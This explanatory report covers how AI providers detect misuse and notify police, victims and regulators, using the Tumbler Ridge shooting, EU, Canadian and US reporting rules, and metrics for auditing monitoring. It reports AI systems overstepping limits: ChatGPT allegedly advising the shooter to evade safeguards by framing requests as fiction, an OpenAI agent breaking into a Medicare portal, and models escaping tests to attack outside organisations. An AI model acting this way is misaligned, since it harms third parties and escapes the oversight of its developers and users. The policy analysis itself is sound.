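In June 2025 OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada, and staff then reviewed it. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, described the review in a letter to Canadian ministers. Staff had to decide whether the user had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but did not report it to the police, because they saw no "credible and imminent planning", which was OpenAI's threshold for reporting at the time.

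On 10 February 2026 the user, by then 18, killed eight people and herself in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia. Five of the dead were students at the local secondary school. About 25 others were injured, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). After the attack, OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), the national force. Once her name became public, the company found that she had used a second account, which its system for catching returning offenders had missed. It reported that account to the police too.

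Accounts of the June decision differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs* summarises a Wall Street Journal report that the user had described gun violence over several days, about a dozen employees discussed alerting the police, and management decided against it. A lawsuit in California alleges that OpenAI rejected two recommendations to refer the account, according to EconoTimes' *Lawsuit Alleges ChatGPT Engaged With Teen’s Attack Planning Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). OpenAI says its reviewers found nothing that met the threshold. Both versions could be true, since the employees could have read the same conversations and disagreed about whether they showed a plan.

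More of the conversations have since come out. CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that an amended complaint alleges ChatGPT helped with 3D-printing a high-capacity magazine and generated elaborate scenarios of mass shootings. These allegations are relevant to how the model behaved, regardless of when the chats took place. Only the chats from before the ban are relevant to judging the referral decision, because staff could not have read the later ones in June 2025.

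The police had information that OpenAI lacked. They had once seized firearms from the shooter over concerns about her mental health, and she had been in hospital under the province's Mental Health Act, according to Gadget Review's *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter’s Plans?*. An officer who knew this might have read the conversations differently from an OpenAI reviewer. But nobody can say whether a referral would have saved anyone, because police might have visited her once, found no grounds for arrest and closed the file eight months before the attack.

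### What OpenAI changed

O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had revised its criteria "several months ago" with experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement. Staff who see a risk of imminent violence may now refer a user even if the user has not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. She said OpenAI would refer the June 2025 account under these criteria if it discovered the account today.

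Suppose one user writes that he will shoot his manager on Friday with his brother's rifle. He has given a target, a means and a time. Another user spends three weeks on the details of past school shootings, writes about classmates who humiliated him and asks how to get a gun without a licence. He hasn't announced a plan, but a reviewer can consider his messages together.

The letter leaves open whether OpenAI applied its looser referral criteria to accounts it had already banned for violence. If it loosened the criteria before February, as "several months ago" suggests, it could have rechecked those accounts and might have referred this one before the attack. A provider that changes its referral criteria should recheck old cases, just as it should recheck old bans after finding a faulty detector.

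OpenAI also promised to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, improve how it detects banned users who return, and periodically review the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", according to Turki (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*.

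Besides police, a provider can tell a user's parents or a contact the user has chosen. OpenAI may notify parents who have linked their account to a teenager's when its system and reviewers detect signs of acute distress. It gives them only the information they need to support the child and doesn't show them the conversations. In April it also announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact for OpenAI to notify if the user may need support. These options suit people who are mainly a danger to themselves, but they would be a poor choice if the person notified might be the intended victim.

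### A referral that led to an arrest

OpenAI's referral process worked in one easier case. In March 2026 a 25-year-old financial analyst in Florida repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포* (박, 2026), a Korean news report, reports that he recorded her hobbies and the places she visited. He planned to wait in the car park of a sports facility, shoot her if she rejected him, and then kill himself. He also claimed to have bought several guns.

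OpenAI's systems detected the conversations, and staff reviewed them. The company told the FBI, which passed the information to local investigators, who arrested the user. He pleaded guilty, and a court sentenced him to eight years' probation, including two years with an electronic monitor.

This user had named his target, his weapon and his deadline, so the case would probably have met even a strict threshold. It is good evidence that a referral can reach the right officers in time, but little evidence of whether OpenAI's looser criteria pick out the right people among those who are less explicit. His lawyer later said that he had owned no guns, which weakens the evidence that he could have carried out the plan, but staff had no way to check this and were right not to wait.

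### What Canada has proposed

Canada's federal government has chosen disclosure over compulsory reporting for now. Its Safe Social Media Act, Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to publish the number of notifications they make to the police about a risk of death or serious injury, and the "criteria and processes, if any" by which they decide whether to make them. Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor who had argued for this approach since March, notes in *Everything All At Once* (Geist, 2026) that a later review would recommend whether to make notification compulsory.

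The bill also requires a chatbot to break off the conversation if a user expresses an intention to kill or seriously injure someone, or to harm themselves. It must then direct the user to a crisis service where a person is available at that moment. DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) calls this requirement "almost certainly a direct response" to Tumbler Ridge. It would help a user who is willing to talk to a counsellor, but one set on violence could close the window, and the police would still not know about the threat.

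None of this is law yet. A parliamentary committee will consider amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026).

British Columbia's attorney general, Niki Sharma, has asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code so that AI companies can be held to account. The federal justice minister's office replied that criminal law already applies to technology companies as it does to others. The Canadian Press' *Parliament to address AI safety* (2026) reports that Robert Diab, a law professor, agrees that the Code needs no change and thinks Bill C-34 would give prosecutors adequate tools.

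The province has also sued OpenAI in California. Sharma says the company refused to give her government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Families of seven victims had sued in April, and 30 more people who were at the school, including students and teachers, filed complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (OPB, 2026) describes their central charge as a failure to notify the police. These cases may resolve more than the bill does, because a court would have to decide whether a provider that sees a danger has any legal duty to the people at risk.

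Published counts of police referrals would help outsiders judge a company's referral policy, but only if they come with outcomes. Suppose a company reports 400 referrals in a year. If 100 led officers to someone who was preparing an attack, the company's threshold may be too high, because staff are probably missing other cases just below it. If officers found no threat in 398, the threshold is probably too low. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists a different figure, the 28 emergency requests for user data that the company received from governments between January and June 2026. Governments initiated those requests, so the figure doesn't show how often OpenAI itself approached the police.

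### The case for a lower threshold

The best argument for referring more cases is that the police can check things a provider can't, such as whether a user owns a gun, has threatened someone before or lives near the school he writes about. A reviewer who waits for the conversation to prove a plan is waiting for facts that an officer could look up in minutes.

Banning a dangerous user makes it riskier to delay telling anyone, because staff can no longer see whether the user's interest in violence is fading or turning into preparation. The ban alone doesn't remove the danger, since the user may move to another company's model or to one on a private computer.

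Critics also object to leaving the choice with the company. Helen Hayes of McGill University's Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy wants a defined legal framework for what staff should do when they find credible signs of imminent harm, "not just a discretionary corporate judgment call" (quoted in Freezenet's *Canadian Government Considers Expanding Online Harms Bill to Include AI*). A company has its own reasons to stay silent, since every referral shows the public that dangerous people use its product. The September lawsuits accuse OpenAI's executives of putting the company's image ahead of safety, but this has not yet been proved in court.

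### The case against

Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so the base-rate problem that makes most classifier flags wrong also applies to police referrals. The Tumbler Ridge account stands out in hindsight. O'Leary's letter gives no figure for the other accounts that OpenAI banned for violent content in 2025 and whose owners hurt nobody. Without that figure, we can't tell how many innocent people OpenAI would have reported to the police if its threshold had been low enough to catch this account.

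Mistakenly referring a user to the police can do far more damage than mistakenly banning them. Officers may arrive armed at the home of someone who is confused or frightened. Futurism reports that critics raised this objection when OpenAI disclosed that it might contact the police, and points to a man whom officers killed during a mental health crisis involving a chatbot. Even after a calm visit, a person may lose their job or have a police record.

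Fear of being reported to the police may also keep people from seeking help they need. A father who has horrifying thoughts of hurting his child, but no wish to act on them, might describe them to a chatbot because he can't face telling a doctor. If he believes the police may read what he types, he may tell nobody. How often this would happen is hard to know, because people who stay silent leave no record.

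Geist argues that compulsory reporting would also affect everyone else, by undermining privacy and encouraging companies to watch their users more closely. The Epoch Times article *Bill C-34's AI provisions*, by a Canadian civil-liberties group, warns that even the present bill could lead companies to monitor users more closely, because its duties are unclear and its fines are large. Critics cited by Futurism expect the grounds for reporting to widen over time, as other forms of surveillance have.

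US law permits a provider to disclose communications to the authorities if it reasonably believes there is an immediate danger of death or serious injury, but doesn't require it to do so, according to *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (de Mello Barreto, 2025). The paper adds that requiring companies to report whatever they find could lead some to choose not to look. Requiring them to search would raise constitutional problems, since courts have accepted mandatory reporting of child abuse images partly because providers remain free not to search for them. Jennifer Granick of the American Civil Liberties Union expects more litigation over what responsibility AI companies have to report, according to The Star's *AI complicates old Internet privacy risks* (2026).

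### Separating credibility from urgency

Most of these objections apply more strongly to automatic or compulsory reporting than to careful decisions by trained people. A rule that sends every violent conversation to the police would overwhelm them and frighten users. Referring only the few cases where a specialist sees signs of preparation for violence would burden police and frighten users much less.

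A "credible and imminent" test requires staff to judge both whether a person means a threat and how much time there is to act. A student who has chosen a school, drawn its corridors and started saving for a gun may be serious about an attack next spring. Under a strict reading of imminence, staff would have to wait until the danger was closer, and by then they might have banned him and lost the ability to monitor him. A distant date is a reason to check more carefully before calling the police, because there is time to do so.

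Companies insist that a threat be imminent partly because the legal exception for emergencies covers only immediate danger. To report a credible but distant threat, a provider needs another legal basis, such as users' consent through its privacy policy. De Mello Barreto notes that lawyers often question whether such consent is enough. Canada's proposed disclosure rule wouldn't settle this, but legislators could state clearly when a company may report a serious threat that has no specific date.

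A sensible policy would set a low threshold for sending a conversation to a specialist and a higher one for telling the police. The specialist would look for steps towards violence, such as getting a weapon, studying a place or a person's routine, or hiding the plan from others. Violent language without such steps is weaker evidence, especially in fiction. But a user who presents a request as fiction may still be planning violence. Mother Jones, a US magazine, reported that ChatGPT had advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter to get round its safeguards by presenting her questions as fiction.

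If staff disagree, someone senior should decide, write down the reasons and set a date to review the decision. The provider should send the police only what they need to find the person and assess the threat. It should withhold unrelated conversations, such as those about the person's health or marriage, unless a court orders their release.

### Poisons and biological weapons

The Wall Street Journal has also reported on accounts that were banned over questions about poisons and biological weapons, without the authorities being told. A test based on imminent violence works poorly in such cases, because a person trying to make a biological weapon may be months from success and have no particular victim in mind. Staff could find the attempt credible but see no imminent violence.

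Reporting everyone who asks would be worse, because toxicologists and novelists ask too. The text doesn't always reveal the purpose, as with the researcher who used Claude to design venom toxins. Grounds for a referral would include a stated wish to hurt people, attempts to buy restricted materials, or repeated efforts to get past the safeguards after a refusal. The natural recipient is a national agency with scientific staff, because a local police officer is unlikely to know whether a list of reagents is alarming. A provider should arrange that contact in advance, because the possible harm is so large that failing to report a banned user needs a better justification than it does in a fraud case.

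### Telling an organisation that has been attacked

The owner of a system under attack needs to know quickly, whatever the police decide. An incident in Australia shows how warning the owner can go wrong even when the provider sends a notice. On 19 June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. No user had misused the agent, but the portal's owner was in the same position as the victim of a human intruder.

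Documents that the government later tabled in parliament make it possible to follow the delay. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the dates:

| Period in 2026 | Length | State of knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | 54 days | OpenAI finds the breach during a review of billions of past agent runs and has recorded it by 12 August |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 days | OpenAI knows, but Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, does not |
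| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sits unread |
| 11 to 19 September | 8 days | Services Australia investigates, and word reaches the prime minister's office and national cyber officials at the end |

The 54 days point to weak monitoring, since OpenAI found the breach only by looking back. The next 29 days are harder to excuse because its security team had already documented an intrusion into a government system. The system's owner didn't know about the security hole, so it couldn't close the hole or check for other intruders.

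The email was fairly good. In it, OpenAI explained how the model had made the server run instructions without a password, and what the model had read. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information, and offered a briefing and supporting evidence. But it sent the email at 2.42 am Australian time, to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia opened it in a routine check the following afternoon and took until 15 September to confirm the vulnerability.

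*Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Three other government systems may also have been compromised. That possibility is a strong reason to notify early, because a government that knows about one break-in can search its other systems for the same traces.

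A provider in this position should phone the owner's security team, tell the national cyber agency at the same time, and keep calling until a named person confirms receipt. The first message needs to give only the affected system, the times, the method and whether the attack is continuing. A full account of what the intruder read can follow. Waiting for a complete investigation protects the provider from having to correct itself, but leaves the owner exposed.

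Individual victims are harder to reach. A provider that catches a romance fraudster may know his victim only as "Margaret", and an unexpected message telling her that her boyfriend is a criminal would look like a scam. The provider will often protect her best by telling the messaging service, which can warn her inside the conversation, and her bank, which can stop the next payment. If she has reported the man, as Jane Doe did, the provider already has her address and can reply directly.

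### Sharing between companies

Banned users can move to another model, and some use several from the start. De Mello Barreto argues that developers therefore need a central system for alerting one another. OpenAI's February 2026 threat report describes bans on romance scammers and on people posing as law firms and US officials, who combined ChatGPT with other tools, including social media accounts, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Closing their ChatGPT accounts left the fake profiles in place.

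Another case in the report concerned a person linked to Chinese law enforcement. ChatGPT refused to help this user plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. But Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes how the user had also asked it to edit status reports about a much wider set of covert operations. The status reports gave OpenAI evidence of activity on services it didn't run. The companies that ran those services were better placed to find the accounts, if someone told them what to look for.

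Companies have three main routes for passing such information on:

| Route | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Jailbreaks and other flaws that may affect several members | Companies outside the Forum may not hear |
| Direct contact | A live case, with account details, times and sample text | It depends on knowing whom to call |
| Published threat report | Methods that any company, researcher or victim can learn to recognise | It usually comes after the bans, and offenders can read it too |

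WhatsApp contacted OpenAI directly with its lead about the scam network in Cambodia, and OpenAI then shared its own findings with other companies. A public report months later could not have replaced this direct sharing, because the scammers would have had time to change their accounts. Public reports are more useful for reaching companies that nobody thought to contact.

The information has to be specific enough for the recipient to search its own records for it. A list of web domains, payment details and repeated phrases makes that possible in an afternoon, but a warning that "romance scammers are using AI" gives the recipient nothing to search for. The sender can usually leave out the rest of the conversation, including anything victims said about themselves.

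Sharing can also spread mistakes. If one provider wrongly bans a security researcher and four others ban her solely because of its tip, she loses access to five services, and four of them can't tell her why. A company that receives a tip should check it against its own evidence and make its own decision. If the sender later reverses its ban, it should tell everyone who received the tip.

### Four situations

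In each of the situations below, the provider should first save the relevant records. The times are suggestions, and the law in some places sets stricter ones.

| | Imminent violence | A named victim, no date | An ongoing intrusion | A vague but disturbing pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | A user says he is outside a school with a gun | A user records his former partner's routine and talks of killing her | An account is copying files from a hospital's network | A user returns for weeks to past massacres and his own grievances |
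| Police | Call at once | Refer the same day if there are signs of preparation; otherwise get a specialist's opinion that day | Tell the cybercrime agency the same day | Specialist review within a day; refer if it finds steps towards violence |
| Person or organisation at risk | Let the police warn them, unless the provider can do it faster | Ask the police to warn her; reply directly if she made the report | Telephone the security team immediately, and repeat until someone answers | Usually nobody to warn; offer the user crisis support |
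| Other companies | Only if they can help find him | The service he uses to contact her, if he is harassing her there | Those whose systems or stolen keys the attacker is using | None, unless new evidence appears |
| Account | Follow police advice on timing if they answer at once; otherwise block further help | Block help with the plan; agree the timing of a ban with the police | Cut off access and cancel stolen keys | Block harmful answers; before any ban, decide on a referral and set a date to look again |

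## Meeting the legal duties to monitor and report

Most of the notifications described so far are voluntary. A few laws require a provider to notify an authority, mainly when it finds child sexual abuse material or when its model contributes to a very serious incident.

### Child sexual abuse material

US federal law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A service must report the material as soon as reasonably possible after learning of it, even if it is a single image. The service must also preserve what it reported for a year, so one that normally deletes content after 30 days needs an exception for these cases.

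Anthropic reported 5,005 items between July and December 2025, or about 27 a day. This count is weak evidence of how common such material is on Claude, because the law doesn't require companies to search for it, and a company that searches harder will report more.

### The largest models in the EU

The EU's AI Act has special rules for general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, requires the developers of these models to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". The rule took effect in August 2025, and the AI Office gained the power to enforce it a year later.

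Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the Act's definition of a serious incident. It is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the following:

- a death, or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
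- serious harm to property or the environment

A voluntary Code of Practice turns "without undue delay" into numbers. Developers can follow it to show that they comply with Article 55, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed it. The Code's safety chapter, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets these limits for an initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to, or probably led to | Time limit |
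|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to physical or mental health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The time runs from when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement. An attack could be in the news for weeks before that happens, so a company that never looked would never be late. To prevent this, signatories promise to review police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. The Code also lists examples of ways to gather information after release. Those that bring in information from outside the company include:

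- feedback from end users
- reporting channels, which may be anonymous
- incident forms and bug bounties
- frequent conversations with people the model affects
- searches of software repositories, known malware, forums and social media for signs of use
- joint research with universities, civil society and regulators

Signatories must take these methods into account but don't have to adopt all of them. They also promise to tell users and other outsiders about direct reporting channels, but only "if available". A company might therefore comply even if it has no suitable form for victims like Jane Doe.

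The Code gives researchers firmer protection. Signatories must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their models, and may not retaliate against them, legally or technically, for testing within the Code's conditions. Technical retaliation presumably includes suspending accounts. Signatories also can't normally delay publication by more than 30 business days, unless publishing would materially increase the risk. Anthropic's biology bounty, by contrast, lets the company withhold consent to publication even after a fix, though it isn't clear that bounty participants count as independent evaluators under the Code.

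Businesses that build on a general-purpose model can complain separately to the European Commission if they think the model's developer has broken its duties, including the duty to report serious incidents.

### High-risk systems and their new dates

Articles 72 and 73 of the Act cover high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Whoever sells the system under its own name must monitor it and report incidents. A business that builds a recruitment tool on Claude has these duties, even though Anthropic made the model.

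Under the European Commission's *Article 72*, the seller must write a monitoring plan and collect and analyse data from customers or other sources on the system's performance throughout its life. The seller must report serious incidents to the national authority where they occurred or, in some cases, to the AI Office. *Article 73* allows 15 days after the seller becomes aware of an incident, 10 if someone has died, and two for serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. The seller may send an incomplete report first.

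Article 73 also forbids the seller from altering the system while investigating in a way that could obscure the cause, unless it has told the authorities first. Staff will want to repair a faulty safeguard immediately, so they should save the old version, with its settings and logs, before they change anything. That would be good practice for general-purpose models too.

The EU changed the AI Act's dates for high-risk systems in July 2026. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the delay applies to the first three sections of Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX, so formally they have applied since August 2026. But the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are in the delayed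 part, so it is hard to see how anyone could owe a report under Article 73 before December 2027. The Commission's guidance on monitoring plans is due on 2 September 2027, three months before the new rules start to apply, which fits this reading.

The Commission published draft guidance on Article 73 in September 2025. The law firm Latham & Watkins concluded from the draft's examples that the Commission wants companies to report a broad range of incidents. The draft doesn't cover reports under Article 55, for which the Commission published a separate template in November, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*.

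### California, New York and Illinois

Three US states have passed laws on frontier models. California and New York define these as models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois's SB 315 also applies from 2027 and adds annual independent audits from 2028.

| | California | New York |
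|---|---|---|
| Normal time limit | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from deciding that an incident has occurred |
| Imminent danger of death or serious injury | 24 hours | – |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; in imminent danger, an appropriate authority such as the police | An office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Can the public report? | Yes | Yes |

California and New York require the same four things in a report: the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain description, and whether it involved the developer's internal use of the model (Counsel Stack's copy of the California statute; IRMI's text of the New York one). A company could write that in an hour, and the EU's Code requires far more.

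The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* reports California's short limit. New York's 72-hour limit comes from a memo Governor Kathy Hochul issued when she signed the bill in December 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes the memo. Hochul signed the agreed amendments on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York may later accept compliance with federal rules instead, if its new office approves them as an alternative standard for incident reporting (Davis Polk).

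The public channels help because a victim or a worried employee can report to the state without relying on the company to pass the report on. Outsiders will learn little, however, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law (legislature's summary, reproduced by Sidley). The state may share the reports with the governor, the legislature and the federal government (Davis Wright Tremaine (2025)).

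### What the definitions miss

California requires reports only of "critical safety incidents". These include deaths or injuries that result from the theft of a model's weights or from loss of control of a model. They also include some cases where a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls.

Misuse by a customer would usually have to qualify under a different heading, the "materialisation of a catastrophic risk". That requires a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. New York's amended law uses similar terms.

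The cases from earlier sections show how much falls outside these laws. The table shows only whether each event fits the definition, regardless of where and when it happened.

| Event | California and New York | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| A swindler takes £18,000 from a retired teacher | No | Doubtful: one person's savings may not be "serious harm to property" |
| A man uses ChatGPT to write false clinical reports about Jane Doe | No | Perhaps, if it seriously harmed her mental health |
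| Grok users undress people in photographs | No | Probably, as a breach of fundamental rights |
| The Tumbler Ridge shooting | No: eight victims died and about 25 people were injured | Perhaps, if the model's answers indirectly led to the deaths |
| OpenAI's agent breaks into the Medicare portal | Probably not: nobody was hurt | Probably, as a serious cybersecurity breach |

Even the European definition leaves much open to interpretation. "Indirectly" could cover a murderer who asked a chatbot to translate a bus timetable, which nobody would expect a company to report. The answer is less clear for a murderer who spent weeks discussing earlier massacres with the model. Latham & Watkins lists the criteria for reporting serious incidents among the questions the Code leaves unanswered. The company makes the first judgement, and it has a reason to find that its model played no real part.

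Fraud falls below California's $1 billion threshold because each loss is small. The studio in China that used Claude to run fake dating profiles talked to at least 25,000 people. Even if each had lost $200 and the state treated the whole operation as a single incident, the total would be $5 million, or 0.5% of the threshold.

A high threshold makes sense because no state office could read a report on each of the 11.4 million accounts Anthropic banned in the first half of 2026. But a regulator could ask for totals instead, such as how many fraud networks a company removed and how many victims it could identify. The EU's Digital Services Act requires something similar from the services it covers, through annual risk assessments. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according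 to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

For misuse below the legal thresholds, US providers have only voluntary guidance. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) reached its second public draft in January 2025. One of its seven objectives is to collect and respond to information about misuse after release. It also recommends that developers consider marginal risk, which is much like capability gain on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale. Providers can use the draft as a checklist, but NIST can't penalise those that ignore it.

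### An attack that causes deaths

Suppose that at 9:00 on Monday 11 January 2027, a provider learns from a hospital in Belgium that criminals used its model to break into the hospital's network. Equipment failed for two days, and three patients died. The provider's logs show that the model wrote the attackers' scripts, while people chose the target and ran each step. The provider has signed the Code, and its model is large enough to fall under every law discussed here.

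| Rule | Does the attack count? | Deadline | Recipient | Minimum content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, imminent danger | Probably not | 9:00, Tuesday 12 January | Police or another suitable authority | No fixed list |
| EU Code, critical infrastructure | Only if the disruption was "irreversible" | Wednesday 13 January | AI Office and any relevant national authority | Seven items, below |
| New York | Probably not | 9:00, Thursday 14 January, if the provider decides at once that it counts | Department of Financial Services | Four items |
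| EU Code, cyberattack | Almost certainly | Saturday 16 January | As above | Seven items |
| EU Code, death | Yes, if the attack probably caused the deaths | Thursday 21 January | As above | Seven items |
| California, normal limit | Probably not | Tuesday 26 January | Office of Emergency Services | Four items |
| EU Article 73 | No: the rules for high-risk systems don't yet apply in practice | – | – | – |

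If staff disagree about whether a hospital network that came back after two days suffered an irreversible disruption, it would be simpler to file by Wednesday than to spend all of Tuesday arguing. The Code accepts an initial report with gaps as long as the company records what it doesn't yet know.

The report should cover seven things:

1. When the attack began and ended, at least approximately.
2. The harm and the victims.
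3. The chain of events.
4. The model involved.
5. The evidence of its involvement, such as the scripts in the logs.
6. What the provider has done or plans to do, such as banning the accounts.
7. Anything the authorities should do, such as warning other hospitals.

The root-cause analysis, including the attackers' prompts and the safeguards that failed, can come later. Until the incident is resolved, the provider must send an update at least every four weeks, so the first would be due by 10 February. A final report is due within 60 days of resolution, and the provider must keep its records for at least five years. It should also phone the hospital's security team and the police on Monday morning, though these rules don't require it.

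The state laws probably don't apply, because three deaths are far below the threshold and people directed the attack. If the model had attacked 20 hospitals by itself and 60 patients had died, both laws would apply. If more patients were still in danger on Monday, California's 24-hour limit would apply too.

New York's time limit is shorter than California's normal one, but it starts later. A company that took two weeks to decide whether the attack qualified would therefore have until 28 January to report it in New York, two days after California's deadline. The provider should record when it first learned of the attack, who was responsible for deciding whether it qualified, and when they decided. Without these records, a regulator can't tell a careful investigation from a delay.

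### EU action against OpenAI and Anthropic

As of 6 December 2026, the European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic under the AI Act. A spokesperson said it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies, as quoted in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). People familiar with the matter expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales.

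The requests followed two incidents in which the companies' own models attacked outsiders. OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and a Claude model reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The AI Office had judged that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests also addressed "monitoring how models are used", so the AI Office may also examine how the companies detect misuse by customers.

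Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies at all, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, which would be a weak defence for any model the companies had already released. The exemption also doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", though an agent that breaks out of a closed test isn't obviously taking part in such testing. According to Stanciuc, people familiar with the matter said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

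If the companies' lawyers win that argument, the Act will require a developer to report when a customer uses its released model to break into a hospital, but not when an unreleased model breaks into the same hospital during a test. The Code's signatories do promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, including its development. But the Code is voluntary, and it can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't.

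## Judging whether the monitoring works

A provider can meet every legal deadline and still miss most of the misuse on its service. Assessors, such as regulators, large customers and the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028, need to know how quickly the provider acts, how often it is right and how much misuse it misses.

### Six figures to ask for

| Figure | What it measures | How it can mislead |
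|---|---|---|
| Time from first misuse to detection, and from detection to action | How long offenders could work | It covers only offenders the provider caught |
| Recall on planted test accounts | The share of known offenders the provider finds | Testers copy kinds of misuse they already know about |
| Precision after human review | The share of confirmed cases that are really misuse | Reviewers may simply agree with the flag |
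| Share of banned users who return | Whether bans last | It counts only the returning users whom the provider recognises |
| Time to answer and fix outside reports | Whether the reporting channel works | Automatic replies can count as answers, and unresolved reports drop out of the average |
| Share of cases that outsiders raised first | How much the provider depends on outside help | A low share can mean good detectors or a form that nobody can find |

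Suppose a provider catches nine spammers, each after one day. It then improves its detectors and also finds a fraud network that has been running for 200 days. The average detection time rises from one day to about 21, even though the monitoring has improved. The median stays at one day, so it doesn't reflect the network at all. An assessor should ask for the full list of detection times, sorted by type of misuse and severity. They should also ask how far back the logs go, because a provider that deletes text after 30 days may conclude that a six-month operation began last month.

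To measure recall, someone outside the enforcement team can open accounts and follow scripts based on real offenders' behaviour. One tester might translate love letters for three weeks and then ask for a fake investment contract, with colleagues playing the victims. The accounts need ordinary payment details and histories, or staff may recognise them as tests. A test with few accounts gives only a rough estimate. If the provider catches 18 out of 20, its measured recall is 90 per cent, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 99 per cent.

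The tester should also record which safeguard stopped each account. A November update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes how developers combine safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring, so that the failure of one does less damage. If the model refuses everything a planted account asks for, the test shows that the refusals work, but not whether the monitoring would have detected the account.

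To measure precision, a second team can review a mix of flagged and unflagged accounts without knowing which were flagged. The assessor needs both precision and recall for the same period, because a provider that bans only the ten most blatant offenders may be right every time and still miss thousands of others.

The return rate has a similar weakness. A provider that never looks for linked accounts can truthfully report that it knows of no banned users who returned. OpenAI's system missed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account, so she would not have counted as a returning user until after the attack. Testers whose planted accounts have been caught can check whether the provider detects returning users by trying to return, first with just a new email address, then also with a new card and device.

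Reply times can also make a provider's handling of reports look better than it is. According to Jane Doe's lawyers, OpenAI replied to her within a day, but she then heard nothing more while the stalking continued. A better measure is the share of reports still unresolved after 30 days, with the most urgent ones listed separately.

Two of the nine influence operations in Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse came to light through outside tips. Investigators from the All Eyes on Wagner project alerted Anthropic to a Russian operation at a radio station in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI passed on a lead about fake grassroots posts in Kenya. These cases show that outside tips matter, but Anthropic chose which cases to publish, so the true share of operations found this way could be very different.

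### Why bans don't measure harm prevented

Anthropic's bans rose nearly eightfold in the first half of 2026. The rise could be due to more offenders, better detectors, stricter rules, or a few people using software to open millions of accounts.

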